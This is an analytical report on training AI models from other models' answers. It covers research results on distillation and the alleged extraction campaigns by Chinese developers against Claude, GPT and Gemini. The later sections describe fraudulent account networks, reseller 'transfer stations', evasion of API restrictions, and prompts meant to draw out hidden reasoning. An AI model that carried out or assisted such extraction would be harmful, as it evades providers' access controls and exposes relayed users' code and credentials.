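The first experiments on chatbots were discouraging. In 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that they had nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that claim by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

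Results differed on tests with checkable answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13B base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training the base model on the broad collection of conversations lowered its score to 15, while training it on about 6,000 examples made to resemble the test raised its score to 27. The broad data did not improve coding or general problem-solving either.

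The students had mainly learned style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also gave a list 13 percent of the time, the student 81 percent, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83 percent. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that building a better base model helps far more than collecting more answers.

Two experiments in January 2025 showed that reasoning transfers much better than facts. In the first, DeepSeek collected 800,000 samples with R1 and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, without reinforcement learning. To test whether a small model could learn as much without R1's samples, DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train one of the six, Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.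 AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

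The distilled model outscored the 32B model trained with reinforcement learning on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. Reinforcement learning rewards a model only for solutions it finds, and a 32B model seldom finds the long, self-correcting arguments that R1 writes. Once R1 had found them, a smaller model could learn to write similar ones. DeepSeek tested only one reinforcement-learning recipe, so a better one might narrow the gap. The team also cautioned that progress beyond current abilities may still require stronger base models and larger reinforcement-learning runs.

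The second experiment, s1, tested how few examples are enough. Muennighoff and colleagues gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They removed faulty and easy questions, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, and to 56.7 percent when software made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Gemini scored 60.0 percent.

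Fine-tuning on the 1,000 carefully selected questions gave a score of 50.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 36.7 percent for 1,000 random questions from the same pool and 53.3 percent for the whole pool. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the selected set beat the random one by four problems and trailed the whole pool by one. The team graded only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 selected solutions as correct, so the student model cannot simply have been memorising right answers. The researchers suggest that Qwen's pre-training had already included a great deal of reasoning and that fine-tuning "just activates it".

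### Coding and tool use

By 2026 developers wanted agents, models that carry out long tasks by using software. Each training example for an agent is a trajectory, a record of every command the teacher model issued, every result that came back, and often the reasoning in between. The student model learns to produce the teacher's commands and any recorded reasoning.

*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest open experiment on coding. The Nvidia team had two Chinese open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, work on 20,000 real changes to software projects in nine programming languages, and kept 207,489 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of the models' work. The team fine-tuned versions of a 30B Qwen model on these trajectories and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing 500 real bugs in Python programs. A general-purpose version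 rose from 22.0 to 56.0 percent, and a version Alibaba had already specialised in coding rose from 51.6 to 61.7 percent. MiniMax-M2.5 itself scores 80.2 percent and Qwen3.5-122B scores 72.0 percent.

On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks, the coding version's score rose from 28.4 to 36.8 percent. The teachers scored about 54 and 55 percent, so it closed less than a third of the gap. Students also scored several points lower when they used an agent framework other than the one in their training data, which suggests that some of what they learned was specific to that framework.

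A student model trained only to imitate its teacher sees only the situations the teacher got into. On long tasks, the student's own mistakes put it in unfamiliar situations, where it makes more mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student make its own attempts while the teacher supervises them. *SWE-OPD* (2026) applied this method to a 9B student that already scored 57.9 on SWE-bench Verified, using a 27B teacher and about 5,000 tasks. Two versions of the method added 2.6 and 3.8 points, compared with 1.3 for a reinforcement-learning method.

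On-policy distillation normally uses the teacher's probabilities for the tokens that the student wrote, so it suits open-weight teachers better than commercial ones. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that needs only the teacher's replies. The student asks the teacher for advice during training, then learns to do without it. On tasks in five domains, with no teacher present, students trained this way succeeded 59.8 percent of the time, nearly 8 points more than students that learned only from their own unaided successes (52.1 percent). Students that simply imitated the responses they had written with advice reached 55.4 percent.

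Skill at using tools also carries over to new settings to some extent. *ActionOPD* (2026) trained 4B and 8B students on two collections of simulated environments and tested them on four benchmarks outside the training data, where average scores rose by 3.3 to 6.9 points. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), an 8B student trained on only 37 traces solved 9 and 11 of 44 unfamiliar tasks in two runs, about half as many as its teacher, which solved 20.

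### When distillation beats ordinary training

All the experiments so far fine-tune a student that somebody has already pre-trained. Distillation can also replace ordinary pre-training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when this is worthwhile. This team, mostly at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss, meaning its average error in predicting the next token of ordinary text:

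L_S = L_T + M × R

R = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

M = L_T^(−c) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L_0))^(1/f))^(−e × f)

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. N is the number of weights in the student and D the number of tokens it trains on. L_0 is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The remaining letters are positive constants that the team fitted to its results. The formula predicts losses to within about 1 percent.

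R is the part that the student's developer can reduce, by making the student larger or training it on more text. M measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher's loss, L_T, falls. Beyond some point, the increase in M outweighs the drop in L_T, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on how well each model can learn, not only on their relative sizes. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on its loss.

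With a modest number of training tokens, a student model distilled from a teacher outperforms a model of the same size trained the ordinary way. With enough tokens or compute, ordinary training always catches up, though it needs more of them for larger students. Distillation is worthwhile only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer that would have to train a teacher just to produce one student would do better to spend all the compute on training the student directly.

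A company that queries a competitor's model meets the second condition because the competitor has already paid for the teacher. But the formula assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every token of a pre-training text, which commercial APIs do not provide. It also predicts the loss on general text, not success at mathematics or programming. So it explains why an existing teacher is valuable and why that value is limited, but it can't be used to estimate how much a student would gain from sixteen million answers.

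### Why some students learn so much more than others

Differences in the students' pre-training help reconcile the pessimistic result of 2023 with the optimistic ones since. Meta trained LLaMA 13B on about 1 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion, including a good deal of mathematics and code. R1's students give a cleaner comparison because they all learned from the same samples. On AIME, the 14B student built on Qwen scored 69.7 and the 70B student built on Llama scored 70.0, although the Llama student is five times as large. On the science questions, which depend more on stored knowledge, the larger Llama student led by 65.2 to 59.1.

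*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) finds that almost all the improvement in small student models came from problems they could already solve in some of their attempts. Problems they had never solved accounted for at most an eighth of the gain. This suggests that distillation mostly makes occasional successes more reliable, at least in small models. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that a few well-chosen trajectories are enough for agents if the base model already understands code and can use tools.

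The range of prompts matters because student models improve mainly on what their training data covers. Training on ChatGPT's general conversations did not improve their answers to factual questions, but training on a few thousand similar questions closed most of the gap with ChatGPT. In the Nvidia experiment, a model trained only on Python scored 43.1 percent on a benchmark of other programming languages, while one trained on all nine languages scored 57.1 percent. Their scores on Python bugs differed by only about a point. A developer that wants a generally capable model therefore needs prompts from every field it cares about, and for broad factual knowledge, the number of prompts may approach the scale of pre-training.

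Filtering out wrong answers does not always improve the result. Selecting examples for difficulty and variety helped s1 a great deal, even though nearly half the chosen solutions were wrong. Ahmad and colleagues got better results on the multilingual test by training on all their trajectories (57.1 percent) than on only those that fixed the bug (49.6 percent). The successful trajectories made up about a third of the total, so part of this difference may reflect the amount of data. But a failed attempt can still show how to search a codebase or read an error message.

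A solution can also be correct but unsuitable for a particular student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that very large teachers, with 235 and 671 billion weights, often did worse than one with 32 billion. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing suitability by showing the student part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish the rest. In *Interaction Scaling*, a small student scored 44 percent on 18 hard tasks when the traces were limited to 1,500 characters of reasoning. With a limit of 3,000, it scored 17 percent because it lost track of the longer reasoning. *ActionOPD*, by contrast, got better students from its stronger teacher. It trains on the teacher's choice of action rather than its exact wording, so an unfamiliar writing style does less harm.

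Distilled models can still copy a teacher's style without its ability. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that they write reasoning traces as long as their teachers' but don't learn when length is useful. The correlation between their effort and how hard people find a problem was 0.34, compared with 0.53 for the models they started from. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student with under a billion weights, trained to summarise text, closed 92 percent of the gap to its teacher on summary length but only 12 percent on faithfulness to the source.

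### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student model can outperform its teacher on particular tests. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a procedure that calls a model many times for each problem. A 1.7B student stayed below this teacher under every training change the researchers tried, but a 4B student passed it. Some students in *Distillation Scaling Laws* also reached a lower loss than their teachers. That paper's formula does not allow for this, because its M × R term is always positive, so the formula is probably least reliable when the student is strong.

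Filtering a teacher model's answers can help the student model surpass it. If the teacher solves a problem once in four attempts and the developer keeps only the successful one, the student trains on a better answer than the teacher typically gives. Using several teachers can have a similar effect, since each may be strongest in a different field.

The more powerful way is to continue with reinforcement learning. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a large Nvidia model came close to R1 on several reasoning tests after fine-tuning on teachers' answers, but passed it only after reinforcement learning, most clearly on the science questions. The team started that stage from an earlier, lower-scoring version of the model because further imitation had made reinforcement learning less likely to succeed. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a similar gain for smaller models. A 7B model trained on R1's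 answers scored 55.5 on AIME, and Nvidia raised that to 69.0 with reinforcement learning, still below R1's 79.8.

Less is known about students that start out almost as good as their teachers, as a leading Chinese developer's models do. Most published experiments use small students. A strong student has less to gain, because the teacher can solve fewer problems that it can't. The coding results fit this. The student that began at 22.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified gained 34 points, the one at 51.6 gained 10, and the one at 57.9 gained fewer than 4, but the students also differed in size, method and amount of data.

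## What is known about Chinese developers' use of American models' answers?

Chinese researchers have published papers that describe training models on American models' answers. The dispute is over whether China's leading AI companies also collect answers secretly and in very large numbers. Most of the public evidence for that comes from Anthropic's records of its own traffic. This evidence is fairly strong on who sent the queries but much weaker on what they did with the answers.

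### What Chinese researchers have published

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an article that AsiaOne published in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

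In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained some of the smaller models in the Qwen family on it. A team from the food-delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in February 2026 that it had used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

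This evidence is hard to dispute because the people who did the training reported it themselves. But the one project with published numbers used only thousands of answers, and GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. None of the three shows a company secretly training its best model on answers from the newest American model. The researchers may still have broken OpenAI's terms, which restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions.

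### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has made three sets of accusations in 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in its February report, then operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory in a letter to US senators dated 10 June, which Reuters saw and Euronext carried. The third set, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out on 10 September and gave much higher numbers. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the September figures for Alibaba, and an article on a Chinese financial news site, 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), gives those for Moonshot and DeepSeek.

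| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before late February 2026 | February |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | before late February 2026 | February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | before late February 2026 | February |
| Alibaba-linked operators | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | June |
| Alibaba-linked operators | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September |
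| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | September |

The two Alibaba periods overlap by five weeks, so adding those rows together could count some exchanges twice. The February and June disclosures total about 45 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a Washington think tank that studies technological competition. SCSP describes the figures as allegations by the provider that no outsider has verified.

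If the September numbers are right, the traffic grew very quickly. Alibaba-linked operators averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day according to the June letter, and 1.6 million a day from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million. At its July pace, DeepSeek, which had looked like a minor offender in February, would have matched its whole February count in a little over four hours. Some of the apparent growth could come from better detection, because Anthropic can count only the traffic it recognises. The September report covered seven Chinese laboratories, including the phone maker Xiaomi's, according to the radio station WDEZ.

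The February report also described what each company sought. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use, and Moonshot on both of these plus data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and the grades would supply the reward signal for reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from censored subjects.

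### Customers' questions sent on to Claude

One accusation in the September report is that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) gives the details in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi service through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Claude's Opus model answered nearly all of them, and Moonshot showed the answers to its customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning for training.

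DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with selected users who reached it through other companies' coding assistants. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company thought he was using Kimi when he sent Claude internal code from several Chinese firms, along with working passwords or access keys. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about this.

This kind of relay gives the developer both a better answer for its customer and a realistic training example. It also means that an American company's chips served a Chinese company's users. Nobody outside Moonshot knows what share of Kimi's traffic it relayed. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges over three months. A rate of 300,000 in ten days would be about an eighth of that average pace, so most of those exchanges seem to have had some other purpose.

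### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic had to show that thousands of accounts belonged together, and then that a particular company was behind them. To link the accounts, it looked for ones that behaved alike. It said DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of queries at coordinated times and shared payment methods. A single query might look harmless, and Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

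For the second step, Anthropic relied on network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a query. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's queries with the company's public product plans, and detected that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

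Metadata that points to named employees is much stronger evidence than a coincidence of timing, since many developers work on similar products at similar times. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three February attributions and that other companies confirmed some of them. But it hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the matches.

### Transfer stations

Chinese developers often reach Claude through resellers called transfer stations, which control large pools of accounts with American AI companies. A station forwards a customer's query through one of its accounts and returns the answer, so the American company sees the station's account and network address instead of the customer's. If the company closes one account, the station switches to another. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

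These services charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary of the US government's September advisory. They can cut costs by buying flat-rate subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among many users. The low price also attracts ordinary programmers, who can use the services to get round both China's restrictions on foreign AI services and the American companies' bans.

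A relayed query is not in itself evidence of distillation, as SCSP also cautions. The network that Anthropic described mixed a developer's queries with those of unrelated customers, which made the developer's harder to pick out. A provider could attribute a programmer's query to a developer that uses the same station, or miss a developer whose queries look like a programmer's. It would also miss a developer that sent no queries and bought saved conversations instead. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct querying.

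### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made similar accusations earlier, with fewer public details. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of getting around its API restrictions to obtain the reasoning that OpenAI normally hides, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects. A year later, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to evade its access restrictions and systematically collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Two competing American companies have therefore separately reported much the same conduct by DeepSeek.

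In February 2026, Google's threat-intelligence group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its reasoning, but it didn't name a Chinese developer. According to Interconnects, Google probably stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the US government's own account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

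The agencies infer that distillation is the core of the companies' work from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone can't establish this. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens of Claude's answers would be less than a thousandth of that. The answers could still have been important, because a small amount of good post-training data can matter a great deal. The agencies don't show what the companies' models could do without distillation, which one would need to know to call it the core of their work.

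The advisory is also only partly independent of the companies' accounts. Anthropic's February report had already described MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning. The advisory's lists of GPT, Gemini and Grok models go well beyond what Anthropic could have seen, so the agencies must have had other sources, possibly other companies or intelligence work.

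Those lists have a problem with dates. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. It later released updated versions, so for seven of the listed models, the table gives the next V3 or R1 release.

| American model | Released | Next V3 or R1 release |
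|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

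V3.2 could have learned from every model on the list, because it came out after all of them. V3.1 came out two weeks after GPT-5, which left little time, but enough for some fine-tuning. No version of R1 can have learned from Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5, because DeepSeek last updated R1 in May 2025 and then built reasoning into the V3 line. That update came six days after Sonnet 4, so there was very little time to use it. The agencies' time window is wrong on any reading, because Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, well after the middle of the year.

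The agencies most likely had a list of models DeepSeek queried over a longer period and attached it to the company's two best-known products. That would be careless, but the queries could still have happened. The advisory is therefore poor evidence about which answers went into which model. In particular, it can't show that the original V3 and R1 were trained on answers from the 2025 models on the list.

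The list also contains smaller errors, such as "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not OpenAI product names, though GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano are. Moonshot also allegedly distilled GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published under a licence that lets anyone build on them. Training on that model's answers would not have required fraudulent accounts or anyone's permission.

The agencies add that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present this as an inference and offer no direct evidence of state direction. The documents Reuters reviewed are consistent with a limited version of the claim. They show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but not instructing companies to distill American models.

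### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build it. CyberScoop reported that Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who objected to the lack of evidence. The September advisory repeated the accusation and added that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data.

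Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied on social media that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have given Moonshot 15 days to research, distill, train and release a frontier model. He joked that this would be a Guinness record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻.

Xia's dates leave out Fable's first release. Anthropic sold Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June, before the government's order, and again from 1 July, which makes about 18 days of access before K3 came out. Even so, Xia is right that Moonshot can't have built K3 from Fable's answers. Moonshot says on its website that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and pre-training a model of that size must have started long before June. But fine-tuning is much quicker, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last weeks of post-training. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation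 case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, which would support the narrower accusation if Moonshot was the company concerned.

### How the companies and Beijing have replied

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. In September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek didn't answer a query sent outside working hours, as 林 notes.

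DeepSeek had given a partial answer a year earlier, when the journal *Nature* published its R1 paper. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's pre-training text came from the web and so included some answers written by OpenAI's models. The denial directly addresses OpenAI's original accusation, but it doesn't cover Claude or any model that DeepSeek trained later.

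China's government has been more combative. In July its Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, CSET's translation of the statement. The ministry was right that distillation is common in both countries, but its denial, taken literally, was false, because Alibaba's researchers had published a description of distilling an American model. After the September advisory the ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and accused Washington of trying to monopolise the AI industry. By 18 September China was threatening countermeasures.

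Chinese officials took a softer line in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against real theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. The offer may have little effect until the two governments agree on what counts as theft.

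One outside explanation is that Chinese laboratories are short of good training data. The technology newsletter Interconnected, whose author had recently visited most of the leading ones, reported that China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to write and check examples. One team had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor. On this view, distillation appeals mainly to independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, since large technology companies can draw on data from their other businesses. The accusation against Alibaba doesn't fit this view well, because Alibaba has many other businesses and Anthropic still attributes more queries to it than to anyone else. Perhaps data from shopping and cloud services doesn't help much in training a coding agent.

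### Who gains from the accusations

Anthropic has several reasons to publicise distillation. It competes with the companies it accuses, supports chip controls and wants the government's help. It was also preparing to go public, and Osmonbekov (2026) asked whether its lead over cheaper rivals was defensible. Investors might prefer to hear that those rivals depend on stolen answers, but the same evidence shows that Anthropic has trouble protecting its product. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement alongside the February accusation, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that American AI companies face lawsuits over their training material. Those lawsuits are relevant to whether Anthropic's complaint is consistent, but they are not evidence about the accuracy of its traffic records.

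The US government has used the issue during trade talks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios's first memo accusing mainly Chinese companies came in April, shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing. Chinese companies risk sanctions and embarrassment if they admit using American models' answers, and Beijing wants to present their progress as homegrown.

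### From queries to training

Even accurate counts of exchanges would not show how much a developer trained on, because an exchange isn't the same as a training example. A coding agent may send dozens of requests to complete one task. At 50 requests per task, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would cover about 3 million tasks. Developers also discard many answers during filtering. Some of the queries had nothing to do with training. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary internal software work.

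Even a small number of exchanges could have a large effect. In the s1 experiment, fine-tuning an open model on 1,000 well-chosen examples greatly improved its results in mathematics, so DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges could have mattered if it chose them well. DeepSeek could also have used them in a side project it never released. Only the company's training records, or testimony from people who worked there, could show which happened.

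The finished models are weak evidence of whether their developers used American models' answers. In 2024, for example, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, but a model can pick that up from chatbot conversations posted on the web. OpenAI has its own query records and an interest in accusing Chinese developers of copying, but after K3 came out, its co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

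## How much computing power can distillation replace?

A developer that trains its model on a leading model's answers can probably match that model with several times less compute than it would otherwise need, though not ten times less. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, gives this estimate but calls the evidence patchy. Nobody has measured the saving directly, but some developers' accounts show roughly where their compute goes, which helps put an upper limit on the saving.

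### Where a developer's compute goes

Developers use compute for experiments, pre-training, post-training data, reinforcement learning and serving users. No company publishes its spending on all five. Epoch AI has come closest, by separating research and development (R&D) from inference for four companies. For three of them, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also estimates how much of the R&D compute went into final training runs, the pre-training and post-training that directly produced the released models.

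| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | no estimate |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

Epoch AI based OpenAI's totals on press reports about documents for investors, Anthropic's on press reports, and MiniMax's and Z.ai's on stock-market filings. The shares in the last column cover twelve-month periods, so for the Chinese companies they don't match the other columns exactly.

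The rest of the R&D compute went to smaller-scale tests, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. These figures are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

The table implies a rough upper limit on what distillation could save. If bought answers let a developer skip all of its R&D compute except the final training runs, it would still have to pay for those runs and for serving its users. OpenAI would still have spent about $2.3 billion of its $6.8 billion in 2024, a threefold saving. The limit is 2.6-fold for MiniMax and sixfold for Z.ai, which served few users. No developer could skip every experiment, so the true savings should be lower, unless the answers also let it use a smaller final run.

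If followers do skip experiments, final runs should take up more of their R&D compute than they do at OpenAI. MiniMax's 22.6 percent fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent doesn't. Even MiniMax's figure is weak evidence, because about 40 percent of its final-run compute went to one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2 percent, though Denain and Wu say this understates the share for MiniMax's other models, since they couldn't also remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. MiniMax's accounts also stop in September 2025, five months before Anthropic disclosed the company's 13 million exchanges, and many of those exchanges may have taken place after the accounts end. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

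### What answers save at each stage

Distillation could save the most computing power on **experiments**, because a follower can copy a result without repeating the search that led to it. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, argues that people underrate this benefit and gives R1 as an example. DeepSeek had a model with 671 billion weights write 512 attempts at each of thousands of training steps before the model reasoned well enough to produce good traces. A follower can collect the finished traces instead.

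The successful R1 run was fairly cheap. In the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek put the compute for R1's post-training at about 147,000 H800-hours, worth $294,000, or about 5 percent of what it had spent training V3. Finding out what worked probably cost more, but DeepSeek has not published that figure. It did publish its method, and other developers have since been able to skip much of that search by reading the paper, so not all of this saving comes from distillation.

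Another model's answers do little to replace pre-training directly, because a new base model needs trillions of tokens. But they may let a developer reach a given score with a smaller base model. Epoch AI found that the Qwen models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pre-training compute for their scores on graduate-level science questions, and orders of magnitude less for their scores on a mathematics test. This difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on the test.

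For broader ability, Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation.

Buying answers from another model replaces chip time most directly when a developer needs post-training data. A developer with no outside model to query has to generate that data with its own. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes that his team used millions of GPU-hours to make synthetic data. That is the same order of magnitude as the entire training of DeepSeek's V3.

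No published accounts show how much of a commercial developer's compute goes into generating training data. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections from 2025, guesses that a leading company will use 20 percent of its compute for this in 2027, and another 35 percent for experiments. If the 20 percent figure is right, a company that got all this data from someone else's model would have a quarter more compute for everything else.

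Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at tasks, and the model being trained has to generate them itself. Answers from another model can still help in limited ways. Fine-tuning on them first, which engineers call a cold start, gives the model some early successes to build on. Another model can also supply the tasks. Anthropic says some of the traffic it detected was used to generate tens of thousands of them.

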